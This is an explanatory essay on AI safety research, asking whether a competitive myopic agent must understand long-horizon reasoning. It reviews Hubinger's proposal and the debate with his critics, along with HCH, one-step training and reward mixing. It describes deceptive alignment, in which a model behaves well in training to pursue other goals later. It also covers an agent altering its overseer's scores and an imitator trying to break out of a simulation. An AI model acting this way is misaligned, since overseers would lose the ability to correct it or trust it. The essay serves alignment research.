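# Must a competitive myopic AI agent understand long-horizon reasoning?

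## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety research, a myopic agent is a system whose objective covers only its next action or a short, fixed period. A non-myopic agent chooses actions for their later effects. Researchers disagree about how much a myopic agent would need to know about the long run, and about what follows if it knows a lot.

Suppose a company spends two years negotiating a licence and uses a model to write its emails. The model's objective is to produce the best next email, and it has no term for the contract that the two firms may eventually sign. To write good emails, the model still has to understand how they affect that contract. A price concession in the third month sets the floor for every later round, and a sharp reply can bring an advantage that week but lose a year of goodwill.

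The goal the model needs is less clear. Perhaps it only needs to aim for the quality of this one email. Or perhaps a system that can work out which email leads to a good contract is in effect already pursuing the contract, and would send a worse email today if that helped to secure it.

### Why researchers wanted short-sighted agents

Interest in myopia comes from a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term with a toy example. Trainers want a robot on a three-by-three grid to reach corner A, but it has learned the objective of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible (an episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward). There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the robot only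 after each of the first two. If it goes to B first, they change its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows all this will therefore go to A until training ends.

The same paper lists conditions for deceptive alignment. The system needs some model of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. It also needs an objective that extends across parameter updates, the changes that training makes to the network. Myopia is meant to remove this last condition. A robot that cares only about the current episode goes to B at the first opportunity. Its goal is still wrong, but the trainers see the error while they can still correct it.

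*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that declines to press it gives up reward now for more reward later. Deception involves the same trade, so the safe agent here is the one that reliably presses the button.

The same post describes ways in which even a short-sighted agent might decline. Agents at different steps reason alike, so each might decline on the grounds that its predecessor also did. Everyone then scores 0 instead of −9. If the −10 instead falls on every agent after step 1,000, an agent that gives itself more than a 10% chance of being past that step expects to lose more than the 1 it would gain. A short horizon therefore removes the obvious motive for deception but leaves some stranger ones.

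Myopia might also be easier to check for than deception. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) argued that a deceptive model may hide its reasoning from whoever inspects it, so inspectors could instead look for a property that rules deception out, and he proposed myopia. He described a myopic model as one that chooses its output by some fixed standard, rather than by the output's consequences as a non-myopic model does.

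### The sentence in dispute

In November 2021, Hubinger returned to the idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, which he posted as evhub (2021). He proposed looking for a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI and would never act deceptively. His best guess was an agent "that only cares about its next action", which he thought could even make a good AI chief executive.

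A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that a model that predicts someone who understands distant consequences must understand them too. Hubinger agreed, writing that no myopic agent could be competitive unless it could "fully understand exactly how to do long-term non-myopic reasoning". TekhneMakre then argued that such an agent is liable to end up with values about distant consequences. Hubinger agreed that this was true "by default but not by necessity".

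That concession about understanding applies only to competitive systems, meaning those good enough that someone would choose them over an unrestricted rival. In his 2020 paper, Hubinger had divided competitiveness into two kinds. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI for. A program that answers every email with "Thank you, we will consider your proposal" is completely myopic and has no need to understand negotiation, but the claim doesn't cover it because it would lose the negotiation.

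So the exchange contains three separate questions:

- Must a competitive myopic agent understand the long run?
- If it does, must it also pursue long-run goals?
- If it need not, is an agent that understands the long run without pursuing it a natural thing for training to produce?

Hubinger gave three answers: yes, no and probably. His critics mostly accept the first. Some doubt the second, while others agree that such an agent is possible but think training would be very unlikely to find it.

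### Five things "myopic" can mean

The vocabulary was unsettled early on. *Partial Agency*, a post from that period, records that Hubinger was calling the idea "myopia", a colleague called it "stop-gradients", and the post's own author thought of it as "directionality". Myopia suggests a limit in time, whereas a stop-gradient is a block in the training calculation that keeps the optimiser from improving a system along a particular route, which need not involve time.

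In the 2021 thread, TekhneMakre distinguished five places where an agent might or might not be short-sighted. The email model is short-sighted in some of them but not in others.

| Sense | An agent is myopic in this sense if | The email model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | training scores only the task at hand and never pays it to lose now and gain in a later episode | Myopic, provided the trainers score each email on its own |
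| Objective | one can compute its objective without working out distant consequences | Not myopic: ranking the candidate emails takes a view of the whole negotiation |
| Behaviour | its outputs do not successfully aim at distant outcomes | Not myopic, if it is any good: its emails lead towards a favourable contract |
| Thought | its reasoning makes no use of distant consequences | Probably not myopic, unless habits learned from old negotiations do all the work |
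| Values | it does not pursue particular distant outcomes | Unknown |

TekhneMakre thought that one kind of far-sightedness tends to lead to another. On this view, an agent with a far-sighted objective or behaviour will by default think far-sightedly, an agent that thinks far-sightedly will by default have far-sighted values, and an agent with far-sighted values will almost certainly be deceptive. Each step describes what usually happens, and Hubinger needs only one to be avoidable. He wants to avoid the step from far-sighted thought to far-sighted values.

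The two also disagreed about the objective row, which caused a fair amount of the confusion in the thread. Suppose the email model's objective is "write what a shrewd negotiator would write". This counts as far-sighted for TekhneMakre, because nobody can compute it without foresight. For Hubinger it is myopic, because it concerns only the text that the model emits and does not rank states of the world. He had in mind optimisers with objectives about their own action "through a Cartesian boundary", a fixed line between the agent's outputs and everything else. On his definition, the agent may reason about consequences to any extent, as long as it does so to get the action right.

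Elsewhere in the thread, when pressed on what was still myopic about an agent that reasons this way, Hubinger answered that it was myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive. This is not a useful definition, because it makes "myopic agents do not deceive" true by stipulation. Defining myopia by the agent's objective leaves open whether myopic agents deceive.

Myopic training is the first row of the table. Myopic cognition, which belongs in the values row, is internal decision-making that does not choose actions for the sake of their later consequences. An agent can have myopic cognition and still reason extensively about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and that no one had yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

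### Rewards, discounting and Q-values

Much of the later evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward in total. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In technical usage, a myopic agent most often means one with γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward r₀. For the button above, pressing gives 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8 when γ = 0.9, so the agent should not press it. When γ = 0, pressing gives 1 + 0 × (−10) = 1, so the agent should press it.

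Zero discounting limits when the reward arrives. It puts no limit on what the reward measures, and Q-values are the standard way to see the difference. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward one can expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Q* is its value when the policy afterwards is the best one available:

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

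Here s is the present situation, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the situation that results and a′ the next action.

Suppose the email model can concede a point or hold firm. Conceding earns 3 now and 2 over the rest of the negotiation, while holding firm earns 0 now and 9 later. If Q* doesn't discount future rewards, it is 5 for conceding and 9 for holding firm. An agent with a discount factor of zero that receives the immediate reward concedes, because 3 is more than 0. If an overseer (the person or system that scores the agent's actions) instead gives it Q* as the immediate score, the agent holds firm because 9 is more than 5, even though it is as short-sighted as before.

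This kind of immediate score from an overseer is usually called approval. It can reflect a forecast reaching years ahead, so an agent will need some way of anticipating that forecast to choose high-scoring actions in new situations. This is the main reason a system with a one-step objective can also have knowledge of the long run.

### Imitators and HCH

Imitation is the other common way to give an agent a one-step objective. An imitator is scored on how closely its output matches what some other process would output. A myopic imitator has no reason to match badly now to make later matching easier. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an assistant that hands a human an overly simple plan because a human carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate. An imitator with a zero discount rate would not simplify the plan for that reason.

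The imitator's abilities then depend on what it imitates, and the standard candidate is HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a hypothetical man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on.

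The regress ends if each Hugh answers what he can and passes down only smaller questions. For the licence negotiation, the top Hugh might ask one copy what the other firm's board needs by year end and another what a month's delay would cost, and then write the email from their answers.

People disagree about whether this would be very capable. A commenter asked what ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries to the level below. Christiano guessed that they could do something roughly as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. If every query were used, the tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, or about three million years of thought, so nobody is going to run it with real people.

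HCH is the target of a training scheme that Hubinger calls imitative amplification. A model learns to imitate a human who has access to the model, and the process repeats. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the model would converge on HCH. An agent that really had the objective "output what HCH would output" would reproduce the conclusions of a huge planning body while caring, in Hubinger's sense, only about its next piece of text. In 2021 Hubinger thought that imitating HCH was probably too weak for the hardest tasks, but he used it because it is a clean example.

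### Two meanings of "natural"

The last of the three questions depends on the word "natural", which the two sides used differently. Hubinger used it to mean that a class of agents was "not too complex on a simplicity prior". A simplicity prior gives more probability to things with shorter descriptions. He thought something like it, with a limit on computing time, was the best available model of what neural-network training favours. TekhneMakre used the word more broadly, so that happening by default was also a kind of naturalness.

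Training doesn't always produce the programs with the shortest descriptions. The program with one polite reply has a very short description, but no serious training run on negotiation would produce it. Training may also regularly produce a complicated set of habits that nobody could describe briefly.

Hubinger's claim is the weaker of the two. It requires only that the concept of myopia have a short enough description for a deliberate training procedure to target and maintain it. He conceded that simply training a model to imitate HCH would most likely produce one with some other objective that happened to correlate with imitation. Evidence that ordinary training produces long-run goals therefore counts against naturalness in TekhneMakre's sense but mostly doesn't affect Hubinger's claim. It is clearer to use "natural" for what has a short description and "default" for what ordinary training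 produces.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Arguments and mathematics can help answer the two questions that contain a "must". They can show that success at some class of tasks requires information about the future, or that a one-step objective and a many-step objective favour the same actions. A constructed design can help answer only the second of these questions, because one coherent agent that understands the long run and does not pursue it would refute the claim of necessity. Hubinger relied on LCDT for this reason. He offered this decision theory as a proof of concept, though he found it less natural than he would like. Estimates of description length bear on whether a design is natural in his sense.

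Researchers can examine a network's internals to check whether a model scored only on single steps during training also computes something about later steps. This gives fairly direct evidence about whether the model understands the long term, but much weaker evidence about whether it pursues long-term outcomes, because finding a forecast inside a network does not show what the network uses it for.

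Training experiments come closest to answering the question of defaults, and they also test whether a short-sighted method reduces performance. *MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward. It reports that this can prevent multi-step reward hacking in cases where ordinary reinforcement learning produces it. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent follows a plan over several actions that scores well without doing what the designers intended. Such experiments show what an agent learned to do, but several different internal objectives could produce the same behaviour.

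The behaviour of deployed language models is also evidence about defaults, on a larger scale than any laboratory experiment. It is hard to interpret because developers train these models in several ways, only some of them myopic, and a long-run goal in the finished model could have come from any of them.

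## The argument that far-reaching plans require far-reaching reasoning

Hubinger wrote his 2021 post as a kind of reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who was much more pessimistic than Hubinger about making current machine learning safe. Yudkowsky answered in the comments. He compared the first of Hubinger's eight steps, finding a simple class of capable agents that never deceive, to belling the cat, after the fable in which the mice agree that a bell on the cat would save them but none of them can put it on. He thought the other seven steps were things to do after the first was solved.

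Yudkowsky asked what "pivotal act" the AI would perform, meaning an act big enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. As an example, he suggested designing a moderately powerful nanosystem, which is machinery at the scale of molecules. A nanosystem works over hours and days, so its designer has to choose the parts for effects that come long after the design is finished. Yudkowsky concluded that the problem itself is far-sighted, and so is any system that solves it, even if the system's parts look short-sighted. A computer can plan, for instance, although its transistors contain no models of the future.

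Hubinger accepted the nanosystem as a fair test. An AI that couldn't design one, he thought, probably couldn't do anything else pivotal either.

### The premises

Yudkowsky did not lay his argument out in steps. With what TekhneMakre added in the same thread, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the work that people most want from advanced AI consists in bringing about particular effects that lie far off.
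2. If a system's plans succeed in bringing about specifically chosen, far-off effects, the system must have reasoned about far-off effects.
3. So a system that can do this work reasons about far-off effects, whatever its parts look like.
4. By default, such reasoning aims at the wrong effects, and it takes a dangerous reasoner to do it.
5. So a system that can do this work is not safe merely because someone built it from myopic parts or gave it a myopic objective.

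TekhneMakre described the premise about successful plans as "some kind of conservation law". On this view, a plan's foresight has to come from foresight in whatever made the plan, much as a moving car's energy has to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky replied only "Endorsed."

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the talk of parts was a distraction. He suggested treating myopia as a property of problems, where a non-myopic problem is roughly one that inherently requires doing things over long periods. He read Yudkowsky as claiming that a good pivotal act is probably a non-myopic problem, and that a myopic solver cannot solve a non-myopic problem unless it is trivial. Hubinger agreed with the first claim but rejected the second.

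### Why the conservation law is hard to deny

Suppose the licence negotiation takes 100 emails, and only one in a million possible correspondences ends in the contract the company wants. A model that picks at random among plausible drafts will get that contract once in a million negotiations. If a model gets it nine times in ten, something has selected the drafts by where they lead. The law already accounts for luck, since it covers only plans that achieve effects someone chose in advance.

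Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who joined the thread later, gave a more careful reason. If you want to reach a shop every time you set out, and either of the two roads there may be closed, your route has to depend on which one is closed. Turner then applied this to the pivotal act. A complicated plan can run into many hidden obstacles, such as the AI's designers trying to shut it down, so a process that carries out the plan reliably has to behave differently depending on which obstacles are present. He concluded that reliable success requires some kind of reasoning about far-reaching consequences, given the hidden state of the world.

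The shop example alone proves less than this, because a driver can take the first road, meet the barrier and turn round without having forecast anything. Foresight becomes necessary when early moves can't be reversed. In the licence negotiation, a model that identifies its early price concession as a mistake only in the ninth month is too late to undo it. Turner's argument works for plans with such moves, and a pivotal act presumably involves many of them.

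An agent could also respond without reasoning by looking up stored answers. Suppose there are 30 possible obstacles, each either present or absent, which gives 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion. Someone could in principle work out the best correspondence for every combination and store it in a table, and a program that only looked up entries would then win the contract. But whoever filled in the table would have done the reasoning. The program would also fail at the first obstacle that isn't in the table, and 60 obstacles would require about a billion times as many entries. An agent that works out its answers as it goes is far smaller and can handle cases nobody listed.

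So it matters where the reasoning happens and what it is for. There are three claims here that are easy to run together:

- Someone or something reasoned about the long run on the way to the plan.
- The agent itself did this reasoning.
- The agent did it for the sake of ends of its own.

The conservation law is a good reason to believe that the reasoning happened somewhere. Concluding that it happened inside the agent also requires assuming that nobody outside supplied it, either beforehand in a table or while the agent was acting. Neither Turner's argument nor the law includes any claim about whose ends the reasoning serves.

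### Could people supply the foresight?

Donald Hobson, a commenter in the thread, tried to design Yudkowsky's nanosystem without any far-sighted AI. He assumed unlimited computing power and a program that simulates physics at the smallest scale. The program searches every arrangement of 100 atoms in a box one nanometre wide for the one that best transmits a turning force. A similar search finds the smallest working logic gate. Human engineers then copy an existing microprocessor design, using the new gates. Each search is short-sighted and has a definite answer, and Hobson said the engineers do the long-term planning.

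This respects the conservation law because the engineers supply the foresight. It is unconvincing as a competitive design because it assumes unlimited computing power, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that far-sighted work always requires a far-sighted machine.

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, made a much more general case for this division of labour. They argued that AI systems could take control away from people only if there were a powerful AI with long-term goals and if, in several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals were powerful. Otherwise, people with short-term AI tools could hold their own against such an AI.

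They distinguish short-term from long-term goals by when someone can judge the work. People can judge an engineer's bridge design or a programmer's module on its merits as soon as it is finished, but nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. By this test, winning a chess game and picking the stocks that will do best next week are both short-term goals.

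Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI throughout. In the first firm, an AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and recommend, say, selling a product at a loss. It can give gaining market share as the reason, which the human executive can weigh. The AI chief executive would instead follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess engine that gives up its queen because of an enormous tree of moves and replies. The people in that firm would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies pay off in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

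Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the future becomes hard for everyone to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule over a few days, but its lead shrinks over longer forecasts until both do about equally well. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps most over medium time spans. They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and those who became doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

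The Swedish numbers are weak evidence for this. Among the company heads in the same table, the average score rises with firm size, from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in the middle group and 6.7 at the largest. Readers of the essay pointed out that boards also select for charisma, experience and connections, and that this lowers the average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. We can also infer little from scores within the human range about a system far outside it.

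A sharper objection to the weather comparison is that weather keeps returning to the same averages, so today's conditions eventually stop mattering, whereas wealth and technology accumulate. A firm that gains an edge this year can build on it next year. One possible reply is that simple rules capture most of these long trends and the rest is noise. But this reply has to hold for nearly every kind of long-range strategy because, as one commenter on Barak and Edelman noted, an AI needs only one that people can't match.

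One difficulty in training long-range planners is that useful feedback quickly becomes rare when a system is rewarded only after a long series of actions, each of which may lead to a dead end. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, only about one attempt in 200 survives 50 steps. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. This difficulty is a reason to expect myopic training, but a model trained that way must still learn something about distant consequences to predict text about wars, careers and lawsuits well, because such text is full of them.

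Most of the tools that Barak and Edelman recommend would need long-range knowledge. They count bridge design as short-term because engineers have standard ways to test stability before construction, but a system that designs good bridges still has to account for the effects of decades of load. The AI adviser has to forecast how a price cut will affect market share. Another commenter objected that science and software also depend on long-term plans, citing Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose value was confirmed only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. But Barak and Edelman deny that a powerful tool needs long-term goals, and on that point they are close to Hubinger.

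A tool can do without long-range knowledge only if a person supplies it. A human negotiator could plan the whole licence deal and give the model a brief for each email, such as "hold the price, keep the tone friendly, don't mention the spring deadline", so that the model needs to know very little about the contract. Whether this is competitive depends on what the negotiator's time costs. For one large licence, it may cost almost nothing relative to the deal. But a company that negotiates 10,000 small licences at once can't write a brief for every email, and it will lose to a rival whose model doesn't need briefs.

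Hubinger's claim about "any" competitive myopic agent is therefore too broad if it covers every useful AI product. It is much more plausible for a system that runs the negotiation unattended, or for the AI chief executive he had in mind.

### Reasoning about consequences to find an action

When Yudkowsky endorsed the conservation law, Hubinger replied that he agreed too. He later agreed with Turner's argument, adding that it was "orthogonal to myopia as I use the term".

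Some of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. TekhneMakre took Hubinger to be proposing a large collection of short-sighted reasoners that together produce far-sighted plans, and asked where the foresight would come from. Reasoners that already have foresight aren't myopic, and combining ones that lack it doesn't obviously create any. Hubinger answered that he was proposing a single optimiser, with HCH appearing only in the description of what it tries to match. To make this clearer, he suggested replacing "imitate HCH" with "imitate Evan", meaning himself.

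Suppose the email model's objective is to write the email that Evan would write. Evan would think about what the other firm's board needs by the end of the year, so the model has to reason about that too. It may forecast the whole negotiation in detail, but it uses the forecast only to work out which words Evan would choose.

A model that tries to match Evan would act differently from one that pursues the contract when Evan would make a mistake. Suppose both models predict that Evan would offer a discount too early and that this would lose the company the deal. The model matching Evan would still include the discount in its email, while the one pursuing the contract would leave it out. Both understand the negotiation equally well, and in most cases they would send the same email.

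This answers the claim that a myopic solver can't solve a far-sighted problem, provided that "myopic" describes the solver's objective. Wentworth had guessed that Hubinger would say something like this, and that Yudkowsky would reply that the foresight has just moved into HCH, which is now either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Replacing HCH with something both capable and safe might be about as hard as the whole alignment problem.

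### dxu's dilemma

A commenter called dxu turned this response into a dilemma. He was arguing as he thought Yudkowsky would, and said he did not necessarily hold the view himself. Suppose a model imitates a far-sighted process. A faithful copy will deceive people whenever the original would, while a copy too rough to reproduce the deception has probably also lost the planning ability that made the original worth copying. On this view, deception is one more way to achieve a goal, and it comes from the same reasoning as the useful plans. A filter that kept the useful strategies and removed the harmful ones would have to contain most of what people value, and myopia is too simple a property to do that.

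Hubinger conceded that an agent that faithfully imitates a deceiver will also deceive, so he proposed imitating something that doesn't. He argued for imitating a safe process rather than running it because the processes that might be both safe and competitive to imitate, such as HCH, are far too inefficient to run directly.

That leaves him needing an original that is both powerful and honest. Hubinger tended to think that HCH was not dangerous, but since it was probably too weak he proposed stronger objectives. In one of them, imitative generalisation, the agent outputs the hypothesis with the highest value of

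HCH's prior probability for the hypothesis × the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true

Suppose the other firm has stopped replying. HCH assigns a prior of 0.3 to the firm's lawyers being slow and 0.1 to the firm having found another supplier. From thousands of old emails, the agent estimates that the pattern of silence has a probability of 0.1 if the lawyers are slow and 0.6 if there is another supplier. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.03 and 0.06, so the agent reports that the firm has found another supplier. The agent can thus combine HCH's judgement about what is plausible with more data than HCH could read. Hubinger thought this objective was safe for a myopic optimiser and unsafe for a non-myopic one.

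dxu replied that such schemes only push the problem back a step. He compared them to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible part harder to find without removing it. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since no law of nature rules out an honest planner, and plenty of people plan well without deceiving those they work for. But dxu was right that Hubinger had assumed a suitable original and had not shown that one exists. When dxu pressed him on exactly this, Hubinger did not answer in the thread.

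The dilemma doesn't affect whether a competitive myopic agent must understand long-horizon reasoning, because dxu and Hubinger both assume that a copy good enough to do the work will reason about the long run.

### A fast copy of Bob

Edouard Harris restated the argument with an imaginary man called Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If engineers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, one year would give him a million years to think of a pivotal act. They can't do this, so they train a model to respond as Bob would and speed up the model instead. Harris observed that the copy is still a "full-blown consequentialist", meaning it chooses actions for their results. Myopic training only keeps the copying process from adding new motives for deception. He thought the strongest objection was that it would be hard to find a Bob whom anyone would trust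 with this much power.

Yudkowsky's own objection was that people would make imperfect copies of Bob first, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone. He expected accurate copies to arrive "many years after the world otherwise ends". Harris elaborated that even random copying errors could be a bigger danger than Bob's character. He reasoned that anyone able to make those errors small enough would already have the technology for artificial general intelligence, and that somebody else would have built it by an easier method years before. Yudkowsky said that this was closer to what he meant, and added that sufficiently strange and complicated uses would eventually break even a perfect copy of Bob.

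Hubinger agreed that this was a valid objection to plain imitation. If all we know about a model is that it behaves like Bob, it is not safe to amplify and perhaps not safe to train, because its real goal is probably something else. The same is true of a model simply trained to imitate HCH. He wanted a model that was actually trying to do what an amplified Bob would do, and the later steps of his plan describe how to get one.

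Wentworth found a more modest argument in the Bob example, that an AI imitating alignment researchers is at least as likely as they are to solve alignment, and may have more time. This holds only if the AI copies them correctly and they do the kind of research that people actually do. HCH fails the second condition because people don't normally work as a tree, passing one another small questions. Wentworth expected HCH to be less safe and less capable than ordinary research.

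Yudkowsky's timing objection is serious for anyone who hopes to use imitation before a rival builds something cruder, and it bears on whether imitation can be competitive. But it is not a reason to think that a faithful imitator would have to pursue long-run goals beyond those of the person it imitates.

### Short-sighted about its own training

dxu asked why myopia is needed if the model imitates a far-sighted process that is already safe. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, offered an answer on Hubinger's behalf, but only to check his own understanding. The process to imitate, which might be a human at a desk or a purely imaginary procedure, involves no neural network and no training. A real model does go through training, which could lead to deceptive alignment. Byrnes suggested that Hubinger's agent is far-sighted about its task but short-sighted about its own training.

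In the licence case, the email model may look ahead to the other firm's board meeting next spring, because Evan would. It does not write a flattering email today to keep the trainers from modifying the model next week. Even if it knew all about the trainers and their schedule, that knowledge would affect its email only if it changed what Evan would write, and Evan has no trainers.

This helps explain Hubinger's remark that the agent is myopic in being non-deceptive. The safety this offers is narrower than the word "myopic" suggests, because the model would still be willing to mislead the other firm if Evan were. Byrnes noted an exception even for deception about training. People might accidentally choose a process to imitate that is clever enough to realize it is inside a simulation and try to break out, and a faithful imitator would then try to break out too.

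TekhneMakre still doubted that an agent could be trying only to imitate Evan, and called the idea "barely even logically consistent". To imitate Evan well, a system has to organise its own thinking and reason about distant consequences in general, which he counted as trying to do something besides imitating Evan. He granted that the idea was consistent in at least one odd case, since Evan is a perfect imitation of Evan.

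Much depends on what counts as trying. A translator working on a thriller may spend an hour working out how the murderer could get away with it, because a line of dialogue makes no sense otherwise. For that hour she is trying to solve the murderer's problem. She drops it once she has the line, and she never comes to want the murderer to escape. The email model can take up the problem of winning the contract in the same way, and drop it once it knows what Evan would write. TekhneMakre also worried that programs which reason like this lie very close to programs with harmful aims of their own, so that training could easily move from one to the other. The conservation law does not settle that worry, which is about what training finds.

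## What mathematics says about one-step objectives and long-run success

Suppose a mining company owns one load of ore and lets an agent run the business. The agent can sell the ore at the mine this year for 3, which ends the business. Or it can spend this year building a road to the port, earning 0, and sell the ore there next year for 10. Later payments are not discounted.

| Action | Reward when taken | Q* |
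|---|---|---|
| Sell the ore at the mine | 3 | 3 |
| Build the road | 0 | 10 |
| Collect at the port next year | 10 | 10 |

A far-sighted agent adds up the rewards from both years, so it builds. A one-step agent considers only the score it gets now, so it sells if the overseer scores it by this year's reward and builds if the overseer scores it by Q*.

Now suppose the road follows a river and is usable only if the river stays low. If the probability of the river staying low is p, building is worth 10p, so it beats selling only when p is above 0.3. If p is 0.2, building is worth 2 and the company should sell.

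The agent can use a table of scores to do well on a hundred rivers that the overseer has already scored, but for a new river it has to estimate from the rainfall and the snow upstream whether the water will stay low. The estimate can be rough because the agent only has to know whether p is above or below 0.3.

### Why both kinds of training favour the same policy

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, used this relation to argue that one-step training offers little safety. He compared two agents, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward function and the other by one-step training on the Q* of that function. The best policy for both is to take the action with the highest Q*. If planning ahead helps the first agent find that action, it also helps the second. Ngo therefore saw no reason to expect one-step training to produce an agent that doesn't make long-term plans.

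He also showed that the relation works in reverse. Let M(s, a) be any function that gives an immediate approval score to action a in situation s. Then M is the Q* of this reward function:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are again the next situation and the next action. With γ = 1, the approvals in the table give the original rewards: 10 − 10 = 0 for building, 10 − 0 = 10 for collecting, and 3 for selling. Selling's reward equals its approval because nothing comes after it.

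The formula also works for arbitrary approvals. If an overseer gives approvals of 4 for selling, 5 for building and 2 for collecting, the formula turns them into rewards of 4, 3 and 2. Building the road and then collecting earns 3 + 2 = 5, compared with 4 for selling, so a far-sighted agent builds, as the one-step agent does.

Commenters on Ngo's argument pointed out that this generality limits what it can prove. If M were filled with random numbers, the resulting policy would still be optimal for some reward function, but nobody would expect it to seek power. The formula also needs rewards that can depend on actions, because rewards for states alone can't reproduce every M. Showing that a one-step agent is as dangerous as a far-sighted one therefore requires looking at how the overseer arrives at the scores.

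The equivalence also fails if the agent can influence its own training, as Ngo acknowledged. Suppose the road passes the office where the overseer keeps the score book, and next year the agent could write 1,000 in it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a reason to build the road just to reach the book. A one-step agent gains nothing this year from a false entry next year, unless the overseer's score for building the road reflects that entry. It might write in the book if it were already in the office, but it has no reason to build the road to get there. Google DeepMind's MONA method relies on this difference.

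Ngo doubted that the difference would matter much in practice. He thought that an agent is unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code, and that one that does so deliberately already has the wrong intentions. He called this reasoning very speculative.

### Why adding up approvals goes wrong

The subtraction in Ngo's formula is essential because it prevents an agent from counting the same payment more than once. Suppose the price of ore at the mine rises and selling now pays 12. Building leads to only 10, so a one-step agent scored on Q* sells. But suppose a developer uses the same approvals to train an ordinary agent to maximize total approval over both years. This agent builds, because it counts the payment of 10 once when it builds and again when it collects, for a total of 20. If the road took five years to build, it would count the payment six times, for a total of 60.

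Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied how much damage this kind of confusion can do. The value of a state is the future reward one can expect from it under the best policy (they measure this relative to the long-run average). They consider an imperfect reward function that mixes the true reward with value:

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

The larger β is, the more the function treats useful means as ends.

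Their example has three states. An agent spends a long time in a common state that gives a reward of 0, then reaches an intermediate state that gives −1, from which it can move to a goal that gives a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state. Suppose M is 1,000 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps cycling through the states earns about 10 per step. Now suppose a faulty reward function gives the intermediate state 50 because it leads to the goal. An agent that maximizes this faulty reward stays in the intermediate state for ever, because 50 per step is more than it would get by cycling. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

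Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed minimum amount of mixing, however small, leads to the worst result once M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. They also show how developers could introduce this mixing by accident. Developers often learn a reward function by having people compare short stretches of behaviour. Someone who compares a half-built road with an empty field will prefer the road, because they know what it is for. The usual learning method assumes that people judge only the reward within the stretch they see. If people also consider what comes next, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps the method learns the value function, plus a constant, instead of the reward.

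The proof of severe failure covers only this small environment, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real systems. Still, the double counting in the mine comes from the same mistake. This is also a point in favour of one-step training, because an agent correctly uses feedback that already includes a forecast by maximising it one step at a time, not by adding it up.

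### Who has to make the forecast

Ngo's main objection was that one-step training makes the overseer's job harder. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the road a score of 0, wait a year and see whether the ore reached the port, whereas in one-step training the overseer has to judge the river before construction starts. Ngo's example was AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. AlphaGo's trainers could use a simple program to check who had won a game. To score every move immediately, they would have needed to understand the advantages of moves that no human understood, and Ngo thought that this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He conceded that for plans lasting decades, somebody has to forecast the results under either method, because nobody can wait that long to give feedback.

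He considered a compromise he called semi-myopia, in which the overseer waits to see what happens and then scores each earlier action separately. This gives the overseer more information, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence what the overseer sees. If the agent can make an impassable road look busy next year, the overseer will give this year's construction a higher score.

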